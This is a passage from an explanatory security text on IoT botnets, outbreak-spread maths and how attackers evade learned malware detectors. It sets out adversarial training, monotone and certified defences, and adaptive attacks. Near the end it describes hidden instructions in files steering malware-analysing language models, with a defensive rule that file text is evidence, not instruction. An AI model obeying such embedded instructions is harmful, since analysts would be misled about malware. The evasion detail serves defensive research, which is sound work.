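A vendor can later correct a miss, which challenges the assumption in both the mixture calculation and the simple cost rule that every miss does the same harm. A correction also shortens the time an attacker can reuse a file. Bishop and colleagues measured this "at risk time" by resubmitting each program for up to 30 days. Engines often began to detect a program days after first missing it, and a computer with two engines was exposed only until the faster vendor responded. But some engines stopped detecting programs they had caught before, possibly because vendors had deleted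 old signatures.

Those programs stayed the same while the vendors caught up. An adaptive attacker can replace a file as soon as products flag it, and a correction that recognises only the old file leaves the underlying weakness in place. Even Microsoft's correction for the Bad Rabbit ransomware, which took only 14 minutes, came too late for nine customers, and later detection could not recover the British Library's stolen data.

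Somebody also has to notice a miss before it can be corrected. A file sent to thousands of people will probably reach a vendor quickly, but one built for a single organisation may not. Even uploading a file to VirusTotal doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognise it as malware. The Plague backdoor went undetected there for a year.

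## Why are misses harder to contain on connected devices?

When malware gets past one detector on an office computer, another security product may catch it, the user may notice something odd, or the vendor may correct its model and remove the file. Most connected devices have few or none of these safeguards, so a camera or TV box can stay infected for a long time. Attackers can use it to infect other devices or attack targets elsewhere.

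### Why the device can't protect itself

*Closing the Loop* (Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay, 2026) states that the vast majority of connected cameras, sensors, printers and building controls have no defences of their own. These devices rarely receive software updates and can't run the security software that companies install on computers. Many consumer devices run no malware detector, so a better model can protect them only if it runs elsewhere, such as on the gateway that connects them to the internet.

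Limited memory is one reason misses are harder to contain on connected devices. *Empowering IoT Security* (Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the ESP32, a chip used in smart plugs, bulbs and switches. The versions it lists have at most 520 kilobytes of working memory, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes has about 30,000 times as much. Many connected devices also run on batteries, which extra computation drains faster.

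Connected devices also use many types of processor, which hinders defenders more than attackers. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of infected devices that an attacker controls remotely. Its makers compiled the malware for seven types of processor, and a short script downloads the right version for each victim. A vendor protecting the same devices would have to build and test a detector for all seven, often on hardware it doesn't make.

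Old devices also stay in use after their flaws become public. ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), a Japanese edition of research by the security vendor Fortinet, lists ten known flaws that the Evooo1Bot botnet exploits. The oldest, in an office telephone system, dates from 2007, and the newest dates from 2025. Attackers presumably still try the 2007 flaw because some of the affected systems are still running unpatched.

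There may also be nobody watching the device. A laptop can show its user a warning, but a sensor has no screen. When Ieropoulos and colleagues put a detector on an ESP32, it signalled an attack by turning on a small light on the circuit board. That worked on a laboratory bench, but nobody would see the light on a sensor in an attic or a field.

Some devices also control physical equipment. One flaw on the Evooo1Bot list is in a Mitsubishi Electric remote terminal unit, which links equipment at a site to a distant control centre. If malware disables such a unit, operators may be unable to monitor or control the equipment. The office clean-up procedures that Dragos warns about could have the same effect.

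Protection therefore falls largely to gateways and networks. Unusual traffic from a connected device stands out more than it would from a laptop, because the device does only a few things and does them repeatedly. An internet standard called Manufacturer Usage Description lets a manufacturer publish a list of the connections its product should make, which a network can enforce. But Korkmaz and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found most manufacturers don't publish one.

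A gateway sees traffic between a home and the internet, but it may not see one device in the home attacking another. Malware that gets onto one device can then reach others that the gateway shields from outside attack.

### How one miss leads to others

Let *R* be the number of other devices that each infected device would infect if nothing blocked it, and let *m* be the share of those attempts that detectors miss. Each infection then leads to an average of

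*m* × *R*

more. We can count on the outbreak dying out only if this number is below 1, which means that *m* must be below 1/*R*. The numbers here are illustrative. With *R* at 20, the miss rate has to stay below 5%.

| Miss rate | New infections per infected device | Total infections, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 4.9% | 0.98 | 50 |
| 10% | 2 | Keeps growing |
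| 90% | 18 | Keeps growing |

When *mR* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *mR*). It rises slowly at first and then steeply as *mR* approaches 1, so raising the miss rate from 3% to 4.9% makes the average outbreak 20 times as large. In the 90% row, which represents a variant that an attacker has adapted to the detector, each infection leads to 18 more, and the fourth round alone adds about 105,000 devices. Under the simple cost rule, every miss had a fixed cost, but here the cost of a miss depends on how many misses follow it.

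The calculation assumes that a detector protects every device. If it protects only a share *c*, each infection leads to

*R* × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*]

more. With *R* at 20, a 3% miss rate and 90% of devices protected, that is about 2.5, and the outbreak grows. Coverage would have to reach 98% to stop it. Since many devices have no detector, extending protection to them could do more to slow an outbreak than improving a detector that already misses only 3%.

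It also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. But a detector that examines files will usually give the same verdict on the same file everywhere. If the 3% is an average over many malicious files, then 97 files in 100 don't spread at all, and each of the other three spreads to 20 new devices per infection. Malware with several versions can fall between these extremes. If the detector misses only the version built for one type of processor, and 30% of vulnerable devices have that processor, each infection leads to six new ones.

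Repeated attempts can undermine a good detector even without a shared weakness. By the retry formula, ten independent tries at each device raise the malware's chance of getting past the detector from 3% to about 26%, so each infection leads to about five more.

*R* depends on how long a device stays infected, not only on the malware. Suppose an infected device can reach one new victim a day. *R* is 20 if nobody cleans the device for 20 days, but only 5 if somebody cleans it after five days, in which case the outbreak dies out at any miss rate below 20%. Connected devices have a larger *R* because they lack updates and people watching them, so a detector has to be more accurate on them than on computers that somebody maintains.

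Two more assumptions make the calculation a poor forecast of a botnet's final size. The first is that vulnerable devices never run out, but as the botnet grows, more and more attempts would reach devices that already have the malware. The second is that infected devices spread the malware. If the attacker's own servers find and infect victims instead, the botnet grows only as fast as those servers can work.

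### From Mirai to Kimwolf

Mirai, malware that appeared in 2016, showed how much damage ordinary connected devices could do together. According to Korkmaz and colleagues, it infected hundreds of thousands of devices and launched some of the largest distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks recorded. In these attacks, many machines flood a target with traffic until it can no longer serve its users. Mirai's source code is public, and malware makers still reuse it.

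Aisuru was probably larger. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimates that it had between one and four million infected machines and says that its attacks routinely exceeded one terabit per second. The network operator Arelion counts more than 500,000 devices, according to *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026). Such counts are uncertain because each company sees only part of the internet and a botnet's size changes from week to week.

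Kimwolf, a variant of Aisuru, spread mainly through cheap Android devices. In January 2026, the security company Synthient was seeing more than two million infected devices, according to Krebs on Security's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (2026). Two-thirds were Android TV boxes with no built-in security or authentication. The Hacker News' *Kimwolf DDoS Botnet Operator Arrested in Canada Over DDoS-for-Hire Attacks* (2026) explains that the malware got in through an exposed debugging service on the devices.

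Once on a device, Kimwolf could also scan the home or office network for others to infect, including ones that a firewall separated from the internet. Krebs on Security reported later in January that researchers had found it surprisingly often in company and government networks. An organisation with a good detector on every laptop could still have had an infected TV box in a meeting room.

On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says that the four had taken over more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record. The operators sold access to other criminals, and some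 attackers demanded money from their victims.

Court documents allege that Aisuru's operators issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid's more than 90,000, Kimwolf's more than 25,000 and Mossad's more than 1,000. Some victims reported losses and repair costs in the tens of thousands of dollars. These losses fell mostly on people other than the owners of the infected devices. The owners may have noticed nothing and had little reason to check.

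Kimwolf came in through an exposed service, and FlyLegit spreads through weak passwords and known flaws, including a home router flaw that has been public since 2018. None of these accounts attributes the infections to a detector's miss. Most of these devices probably had no detector, which in the spread calculation is the same as a miss rate of 100%. The botnets are good evidence of how far malware spreads when nothing on the device stops it, but not of how often learned detectors fail on such devices.

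### After the March 2026 operation

Investigators seized domains and servers that the operators used to control the four botnets. That can stop attacks quickly, but it doesn't repair the devices. If a TV box has an exposed debugging service, the service stays exposed, and another attacker can find it. In May, Canadian police arrested a man whom US prosecutors accuse of operating Kimwolf, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported.

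Cloudflare (2026), which blocks DDoS attacks for its customers, counted 805 attacks above one terabit per second between April and June, more than six times as many as in the previous quarter. The number fell to 251 in the following three months, which Cloudflare says is "possibly" a result of the action against the four botnets.

The timing only weakly supports that explanation. If the March operation were the main cause, we would expect a fall in the second quarter, but the number rose sixfold. The effect may have been slow, or something else may have caused both changes. Even 251 is nearly twice the first-quarter number, which must have been below 135. Smaller attacks also became much more common. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier.

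Mirai's descendants remain active. In August alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai attacks, about a fifth of the attack traffic it blocked at the network layer that quarter. One Mirai attack lasted more than two days. Arelion attributes about a third of the DDoS traffic on its network to Aisuru. Tarre's July article doesn't include when Arelion collected the data, so we can't tell from it whether Aisuru survived the March operation.

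Evooo1Bot, a new botnet, has been attacking devices since July 2026. It combines Mirai's attack code with encrypted communications, a password-guessing tool and other functions. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the botnet turns devices into lasting proxies, which relay other people's traffic so that it seems to come from the device's owner. This traffic is harder for a gateway to recognise than a flood, because relayed web pages can look much like ordinary use.

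FlyLegit is far smaller but still growing. Researchers in China counted about 2,015 active devices there between September 3 and 8, and as many as 427 came online in a single day. The malware survives a restart, so owners can't remove it just by rebooting the device. Its operators move the files to new download servers about once a week, so a gateway's list of blocked addresses soon goes out of date.

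In the largest recent case, Google and other companies dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes, in November 2026. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the boxes were sold with the malware already installed, and that Google holds the manufacturer, Videostrong, responsible. Experts involved in the action expected it to cut the botnet off from more than ten million other infected systems, including Android-based healthcare devices and karaoke machines.

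The spread calculation doesn't apply to XCPE, because the boxes didn't need to infect one another. A detector could still have caught the malware when a shop or importer tested a box, or when the box began relaying strangers' traffic. The number of devices affected by a miss would have depended on how many boxes the manufacturer sold, and one miss during testing could have let through a whole shipment.

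Attackers can make money by relaying other people's traffic through infected devices, which gives them a reason to keep devices infected quietly for years. An owner may notice a slow connection when a device is flooding a target, but probably won't notice it relaying a little traffic all day. In July 2026 the FBI seized the website of NetNut, a service that sells relayed connections. Krebs on Security (2026) had published findings from several security firms linking NetNut to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices.

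### Too few files to learn from

Even where someone can run a learned detector for these devices, there is much less malware to train it on. Most malware for Linux-based devices is in ELF, the standard format for Linux programs, but only 32,386 of the files in *EMBER2024*, or 1%, are ELF files. Joyce and colleagues based the number of files in each format on how many they could find, and ELF was the rarest of the six.

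The training set has 26,000 ELF files, half of them malicious. If those 13,000 were spread evenly over the seven processor types that FlyLegit targets, a model would have fewer than 1,900 for each. The true figure for connected devices is probably lower, because servers run ELF programs too. ELF also doesn't cover every device. TV boxes usually run Android, for which the dataset has about eight times as many files, and the smallest chips run neither Linux nor Android.

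The model also gets less information about each ELF file. Only 696 of the 2,568 features in *EMBER2024* apply to files other than Windows programs, and these cover general properties such as size, byte frequencies and text strings. The features that describe a program's internal structure work only for Windows files.

Despite this, the detectors did well on ordinary ELF malware. A model that Joyce and colleagues trained only on ELF files reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.993. It also did better than the general model on ELF malware that antivirus products had at first missed, even though the general model was trained on a hundred times as many files, in all six formats. On this malware, the general model ranked a harmless file as more suspicious than a malicious one about one time in 10, compared with about one time in 15 for the ELF model. Simply adding more Windows files is therefore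 unlikely to solve the problem.

The shortage makes testing harder as well as training. The test set has 3,000 harmless ELF files, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean three false alarms. A detector that raised none in this test could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. A manufacturer with a million devices in use would need a much larger test before letting a detector delete files automatically.

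Other researchers often can't check or build on results about device malware. Qian and colleagues found that 47.8% of the papers they reviewed didn't disclose their data, and only 31.9% made all of it public. Five sources accounted for about 64.5% of all dataset use. One was IoT-23, which Lyon and colleagues used to test their models. When many teams tune their detectors on the same few datasets, good scores may partly reflect quirks of those datasets, as they may have in the 2019 attack on a device-malware detector.

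### What small hardware can run

Researchers have usually tested detectors for connected devices in simulations or on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi, which run a full operating system. Ieropoulos and colleagues used an ESP32, a microcontroller without a full operating system. They set it up as a temperature and humidity sensor that sent readings to a server, and recorded its traffic for 24 hours while scripts attacked it at random times. The attacks included floods of traffic and attempts to intercept its communications.

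A small neural network trained to separate normal traffic from attacks took up 26 kilobytes and reached an F1 score of 96%. A decision tree trained for the same task reached 99% but needed much more storage. Both ran on the device, so memory alone doesn't rule out a learned detector even on very cheap hardware.

Power use was a bigger problem. The device used 0.355 watts in normal operation, 0.630 watts when it checked packets against simple rules, and 0.930 watts when it also ran the neural network. Running everything continuously would drain a battery about 2.6 times as fast as normal operation. The device avoided most of this extra drain by running the neural network only when the rules found something suspicious, but an attacker could keep the network running by repeatedly sending suspicious packets.

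The detector could also stop the device from doing its job. In an early version, a flood of traffic kept the model so busy that the sensor could no longer send its readings. The researchers fixed this by running the model on one of the chip's two processor cores and everything else on the other. Most microcontrollers have only one core, so this wouldn't work on them.

These results are weak evidence of how much malware such a detector would miss. The detector looked for attacks arriving over the network, not for malicious programs, and F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score. All the data came from one device with very regular traffic. The scripts didn't change in response to the detector, so the experiment didn't test an adaptive attacker. The researchers warn that a model this small may recognise the attacks it has learned and fail on new ones.

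Korkmaz and colleagues put the detector on the network instead. It learned only from normal traffic and raised an alarm when a device behaved differently. On one test device, it detected all 24 attacks, which covered eight types at three levels of intensity. Varying the intensity is a useful test, but an opponent who watches for alarms and adjusts would be much harder to detect. The researchers also generated the normal traffic with their own program, and a real household's traffic would be less orderly.

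Their main aim was to show what a network can do after an alarm. The system disconnected the device in an average of 336 milliseconds, then took another 112 milliseconds to cancel the digital certificate the device needed to reconnect. In the spread calculation, this lowers *R* by shortening the time a device can infect others. But it doesn't shorten the time before the alarm, and it has no effect if the detector misses the infection.

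Automatic disconnection also makes false alarms more disruptive. The system cancels a device's certificate without human approval, and the device stays offline until someone issues a new one. That may be acceptable for an office printer, but not for a medical monitor or a unit that controls machinery. The method relies on login equipment that many companies already have but most homes don't, so it would do little to contain the TV boxes and cameras that made up most of Kimwolf and Aisuru.

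Devices like the XCPE boxes pose a further problem for any detector that learns what is normal by monitoring a device's traffic. If a box relays strangers' traffic from the day its owner plugs it in, the detector may learn that traffic as normal and never raise an alarm.

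## Can detectors be made robust, and at what price?

Developers can make a learned detector much harder to fool, but every defence covers only some of the changes an attacker could make. Defences also usually cause more errors on ordinary files, require more computing, or both. A few come with a mathematical proof of robustness, but it holds only for the kinds of change that the proof assumes.

### Training on attacked malware

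In adversarial training, developers attack their own detector, label the malware that gets through as malicious, and train the model on it. Write *θ* for the model's internal values, *x* for a program, *y* for its correct label and *A*(*x*) for all the altered versions of it that an attacker could make. Training then looks for the *θ* that gives

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *x*′ in *A*(*x*) of loss(*g*_θ(*x*′), *y*) ].

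The loss measures how far the model's score is from the correct label. The inner part finds the altered version with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the model to minimize the loss on those versions. Nobody can check every version in *A*(*x*), so training uses an attack program to approximate the inner part. The model learns to resist the versions that program finds, but others may still fool it.

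McFadden and colleagues used REPLICANT, their learned attack on Android detectors, to harden the same seven types of detector they had fooled. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker with full access to the detector, collected every altered app that evaded it, and retrained the detector on those apps too. With a fixed amount of attacker training, the number of new evasive apps fell sharply after five rounds, so they doubled the amount of training every five rounds. For comparison, they hardened the detectors with an older attack, APG, which always adds whichever piece of code lowers the detector's score most.

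| Attack used to harden the detectors | REPLICANT's success afterwards | APG's success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Hardening detectors with REPLICANT kept the average success rates of both REPLICANT and APG attacks below 17%. Detectors hardened with APG were about six times as vulnerable to REPLICANT, and about twice as vulnerable to APG, as those hardened with REPLICANT. Even so, APG got 51.2% of the malware past one neural network that had trained on REPLICANT's output.

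McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. APG makes the same greedy choices each time, so its output covers only a small part of what an attacker could do. A simple linear detector gained nothing from that output, and APG still succeeded against it every time after 15 rounds. REPLICANT tries many routes while learning, and the researchers kept the successful apps from all of them.

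Hardening with REPLICANT lowered the average F1 score on unaltered apps from 0.804 to 0.748 in the first month of testing. The worst-affected detector's score fell from 0.787 to 0.608. Over three years, both the hardened detectors and the originals scored poorly, but the hardened ones did slightly better (0.295 against 0.267), perhaps because the altered apps had exposed them to more varied malware.

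### How the protection wears off

The protection weakens when attackers find new kinds of change. In a further test, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using half of the available code additions. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it had the full set. The detectors had learned to recognise the additions used in training but little about disguised malware in general.

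Training a detector against one attack may not protect it from another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares an attack that uses gradients to adjust a model's input numbers with MalGuise, which alters the malware itself. Training against either attack reduced that attack's success, but training against MalGuise gave no protection from the gradient attack, and training against the gradient attack did not consistently help against MalGuise. Rullo points out that many evaluations of adversarial training use the same attack to produce the training and test files, which would conceal this weakness.

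Detectors of network attacks, which a gateway might run, also improve unevenly with adversarial training. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), this training cut the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%, but the gain depended on the type of attack and the altered samples used in training.

Training on altered malware can weaken a detector if the labels are wrong. Košťál and Jureček found that such malware made their classifier more robust when labelled correctly, but severely damaged it when labelled benign. Developers who collect evasive files from the wild run this risk because they usually take labels from antivirus verdicts, which are most likely to be wrong for these files.

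The regular retraining that detectors need to keep up with drift can also undo their hardening. McFadden and colleagues simulated this retraining by adding 400 newly labelled apps each month, choosing the ones the detector was least sure about.

| How the developer maintains the detector | Average F1 over three years | Attack success with full access | Attack success with verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
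| No hardening, no updates | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| No hardening, monthly retraining | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening once, no updates | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, monthly retraining | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening once, then retraining each month with freshly attacked malware | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

With retraining only on new apps, attack success climbed back to about 20%. Adding a round of attacks to each monthly update kept it below 1% and barely lowered F1.

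That last row looks better than it should because the attackers in this test did not adapt. McFadden and colleagues trained them once, at the start, and reused them for three years. Hardened detectors with no updates let through only 0.1% of the malware here, compared with 9.9% in the earlier test, where the attacker had full access to the hardened detector. Monthly hardening probably helps a good deal against an attacker who also learns every month, but this experiment did not measure how much.

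### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Another defence makes harmless-looking additions useless. The invented detector's weakness was that it gave negative weights to a settings window and help text. Suppose its developer sets both weights to zero. The malware now scores 3.5 with or without them, so the detector catches it. But the score of a legitimate remote-administration tool with all four features rises from 1.7 to 3.5, which causes a false alarm. Raising the threshold above 3.5 would clear both the tool and the malware.

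A detector is monotone if its score never falls when a program gains a feature. For a program with features *S* and any added features *O*,

*g*(*S* ∪ *O*) ≥ *g*(*S*).

If a monotone detector flags a piece of malware, an attacker can't evade detection by adding material to it, even with full knowledge of the model, so the developer doesn't have to guess which additions the attacker will choose.

The loss in detection can be severe, but it depends a great deal on the data. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites an earlier monotone detector that caught only 62% of malware over time in a collection of more than 1.1 million programs. The paper's own monotone classifiers averaged 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDFs.

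*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) introduces MalSets, a monotone Android detector designed to reduce this drawback. A general text model first converts the name of each feature, such as a permission, into a list of numbers. A small neural network turns that list into 200 values. For each position, MalSets keeps the highest value among all the app's features, and the final score is a weighted sum of these maxima with no negative weights. An added feature can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so it can't lower the score. Most neural detectors add the values up instead, which lets harmless features cancel suspicious ones.

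Reading the names as text also lets MalSets use features that didn't exist when it was trained. Of the distinct features in the test period, 85% had never appeared in the training year.

Herzog and colleagues used the same collection of Google Play apps as the REPLICANT experiments, with monthly retraining, and let attackers add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version | Strongest attack on the ordinary version | Strongest attack on the monotone version |
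|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.305 | 0.236 | 100% | 0% |
| Decision trees | 0.381 | 0.239 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0.375 | 0.131 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets design | 0.481 | 0.384 | 96.5% | 0% |

Monotonicity reduced MalSets' F1 score by a fifth and the neural network's by almost two-thirds. MalSets still did better on unaltered apps than ten of the twelve established detectors in the comparison.

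When the researchers altered every malicious app and let analysts label some of the altered apps each month, the ordinary version of the design recovered to an F1 score of 0.367 under attack, close to MalSets' 0.384. An attacker could prevent much of this recovery by disguising each app so well that the detector did not send it to an analyst. The ordinary version's score then fell to 0.303, while MalSets stayed at 0.384.

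If a harmless app contains every feature that a monotone detector can see in a malicious one, as the remote-administration tool does, the detector must score the harmless app at least as high. It can't catch such malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues put the share of such malware at 32% for detectors that read a fixed list of 10,000 features, and at 3% for those that read every feature. Reading more features is therefore one way to reduce false alarms.

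The developer also has to constrain every part of the model that an addition can affect. When the researchers removed negative weights from only the last layer of a neural network, the network's F1 score fell from 0.375 to 0.175, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time.

An attacker may still get past even a correctly built monotone detector in two ways. The first is to remove or conceal the features that identify the malware, an attack that Herzog and colleagues excluded from their tests. The second is to tamper with the training data, for example by adding malicious features to harmless samples so that the model learns to ignore those features.

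### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter a detector's verdict. One example is a monotone detector, whose score can only rise as its features rise. Gimenez and colleagues prove in general that if an attacker's changes can only increase the features, no sequence of those changes can turn such a detector's verdict from "malicious" to "benign". They also prove the converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one applied to suitably transformed features.

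The condition on the features is easy to violate. The standard *EMBER* features for Windows programs include each byte value's share of the file, and an attacker can lower one share by adding other bytes. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs for each detector. Monotone decision trees using the *EMBER* features resisted every attack on 73.5% of the programs, slightly worse than the 75.0% for ordinary trees. With 40 hand-picked features that an attacker can't easily lower, the monotone trees resisted every attack, but their area under the ROC curve was 0.762, compared with 0.923 for ordinary trees with the same features.

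The team's other design, ERDALT, learns suitable features from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one Windows function with another that does the same job, the first function's count falls by one and the second's rises by one, so the first count is unreliable. The sum of the two counts doesn't change, so a detector can safely use it.

ERDALT looks for such combinations automatically. Write *δ* for the effect of one of the attacker's changes on the features. The first layer of the model, *L*, only adds and subtracts weighted features, and training pushes it towards *L*(*δ*) ≥ 0 for every change in the examples. After *n* changes,

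*L*(*x* + *δ*₁ + … + *δ*ₙ) = *L*(*x*) + *L*(*δ*₁) + … + *L*(*δ*ₙ) ≥ *L*(*x*).

The rest of the model is monotone, so the score can't fall. ERDALT is therefore provably robust if its training examples include every effect an attacker's changes can have. Developers can't know that they do, so Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT empirically robust and reserve "certifiably" for the first method.

In tests, ERDALT resisted all attacks on 96.0% of programs, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary neural network, and had a slightly higher ROC area (0.930 versus 0.916). Simpler methods did at least as well. A random forest that used only features whose values the example attacks never lowered had a ROC area of 0.952, and none of the attacks fooled it. Each attack had only 60 seconds per program, so an attacker with more time might have done better against all of these detectors.

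### Voting on pieces of a file

Detectors that read raw bytes need a different kind of certificate. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, split a file into chunks of equal size, classify each chunk separately and take a majority vote. Added content then affects only a limited number of votes. If the chunks are *z* bytes long and the attacker inserts a block of *p* bytes, at most

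*k* = ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 1

chunks can change or appear, where the brackets mean rounding up. The file stays "malicious" if the malicious votes outnumber the benign votes by at least *k*. If the attacker overwrites existing bytes, the lead has to be 2*k*, because each affected chunk can take a vote from one side and give it to the other.

If a 512,000-byte file has 1,000 chunks, of which 800 vote malicious and 200 benign, the lead of 600 votes protects against any single insertion of up to 306,688 bytes, about 60% of the file's size. It also protects against overwriting any single block of up to 153,088 bytes. But the guarantee covers far fewer bytes when the changes are small and scattered. The formula counts two chunks for each two-byte edit, so it covers at most 150 scattered edits, a total of 300 bytes.

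Gibert and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of files that a detector is guaranteed to classify correctly despite insertions of a given size. For MalConv with 512-byte chunks, it was 94.9% when the insertion was a tenth of the file's size, 85.6% when it was half, and zero once it was as large as the original file, because the new chunks could then outvote all the old ones. Malware authors can easily double a file's size, so the guarantee doesn't cover some ordinary disguises.

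MalConv's accuracy on unaltered files fell only slightly, from 97.0% to 96.1%. Another network lost about two percentage points on the test files but more than eleven on a separate validation set. The researchers used only files of one megabyte or less, about half of them malicious, so these accuracies may not carry over to real use.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, take a vote over many copies of the whole file, each with most of its bytes deleted at random. A small edit rarely survives the deletion, so it rarely changes a vote. This certificate covers insertions, deletions and replacements anywhere in the file, which makes it broader than chunk voting in kind but far smaller in size. If each byte has a probability *d* of deletion and a share *v* of the copies vote for the winning verdict, the guarantee covers

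log(1.5 − *v*) / log *d*

bytes, rounded down. With 99.5% of bytes deleted and a unanimous vote, that is 138 bytes. The median file in the main test came within one byte of this limit, at 137 bytes, or 0.06% of its size.

Deleting more bytes extends the guarantee but gives the model less input. At a 99.5% deletion rate, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. At 99.9%, the guarantee covered 688 bytes for the median file, but accuracy fell to 83.7%. A second collection was harder, with accuracy falling to 86.9% for a guarantee of 68 bytes.

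Attacks on learned detectors often add thousands of bytes. When Gibert and colleagues let an attack change or add 10,000 bytes, the random-deletion version of MalConv went from detecting 97.8% of the malware to 73.8%. The undefended version fell only to 85.0%, and the version with chunk voting fell from 96.8% to 95.8%. Gibert's team was promoting chunk voting, but the drop for random deletion is consistent with its certificate, which covers only far smaller edits. In tests by Huang and colleagues, random deletion did better than the undefended model against four of six other attacks.

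Certificates can also apply to features. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) sort 2,381 features of a Windows program into groups of about 50, blank out a random fifth of the groups and add noise to some of the rest. They do this 50 times and take a vote. The verdict is guaranteed not to change as long as the features move less than a certain distance. The guarantee doesn't identify which edits to a program stay within that distance, and one edit can alter many features at once.

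All these certificates guarantee only that a verdict is stable, so they don't help the victim if the detector already misses a piece of malware. Certification can also make false alarms harder to control. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows detectors. It set the uncertified ones to a false-alarm rate of 1% but left the certified ones on a plain majority vote, because changing their output might invalidate the certificate. Huang's team avoided this problem by building an adjustable threshold into the proof.

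### Why so many defences fell

Defences without a proof of robustness have often failed. Huang and colleagues recount that researchers defeated six of nine defences accepted for a 2018 machine-learning conference months before it took place, and later defeated another thirteen. Most of these protected image models. Their developers' main mistake was to test the defences with attacks designed for undefended models, which is just as easy to do with malware detectors.

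Some defences block an attack without removing the inputs that fool the model. Rounding a model's inputs, for instance, can make its gradients useless to an attack that follows them. The evasive files still exist, and an attacker can find them by estimating the gradients, practising on a substitute model or trying random changes.

The results in Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (2025) call for this kind of caution. Their detector rounds its features more coarsely when it is unsure about a file, and attacks succeeded about 34% of the time. It did particularly well against one gradient-based attack, which they attribute to the rounding disrupting the gradients. They included attacks meant to cope with rounding, but every attack used gradients and changed feature values directly, so we don't know how the detector would fare against altered programs or attacks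 that search by trial and error.

An adaptive test assumes that the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. Skipping it can produce very misleading figures. After McFadden and colleagues hardened a random forest with APG, APG attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time and REPLICANT attacks 77.4%. While developing MalSets, Herzog and colleagues built a detector that kept the highest values but still allowed negative weights. It missed 32.4% of malware under one attack and 97.1% under another. In either case, a developer who had run only the first attack would have thought the detector fairly safe.

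Herzog and colleagues adapted their strongest attack to MalSets. They used the detector's own structure to calculate the exact effect of every possible addition, which cut the work at each step from about a trillion operations to about a million. The attack still failed every time, as the proof guarantees. The proof also rules out any cleverer attack that makes only the changes it covers.

### Defences around the model

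A vendor can also make evasion harder without changing the model, for example by adding a detector that works differently. McFadden and colleagues' results suggest that this helps mostly while attackers don't know what the added detector is. One of their seven Android detectors, unlike the others, had learned by trial and error. When the attacker had practised on a different type of model, with different features and training data from another year, a finished file got past this detector only 4.2% of the time. An attacker who could respond to its verdicts succeeded 41.1% of the time within twenty tries, and one who had practised on the same type of detector succeeded 90.2% of the time.

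Behaviour monitoring makes attackers disguise what their malware does as well as what it looks like. In AV-Comparatives' test, it stopped most of the malware that file scans had missed, but Digregorio's team showed that attackers can disguise behaviour too.

Vendors can keep a private variation of the model, as Google did when it added secret scrambling to Gmail's file sorter. Retraining the same design on different data hides much less from attackers. REPLICANT succeeded 96.6% of the time against detectors that shared its practice model's type and features but had learned from different apps. Vendors can also change the model repeatedly, though Chaudhary and Doppalpudi warn that such defences need complex coordination and can be unpredictable to manage.

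Query limits have to be strict to matter. REPLICANT needed an average of 3.6 tries per app with a closely matched practice model, and 8.5 when the model, features and training year all differed. A limit of two or three tries would force the attacker to rely more on finished files, but it would also hinder customers who have many files to check.

Language models that analyse malware should also treat any text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction, a rule Fetterman recommends for dealing with hidden instructions. A system can put the file's contents in a separate, clearly marked part of the input and ask the model for specific findings that other software can check. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the model still processes the analyst's question and the attacker's text in the same way, so the system around the model matters more. If a refusal or a missing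 answer sends the file to another detector, and the model can't overrule a serious alarm alone, an attacker gains much less from getting the model to label a file harmless.

### What a small device can run

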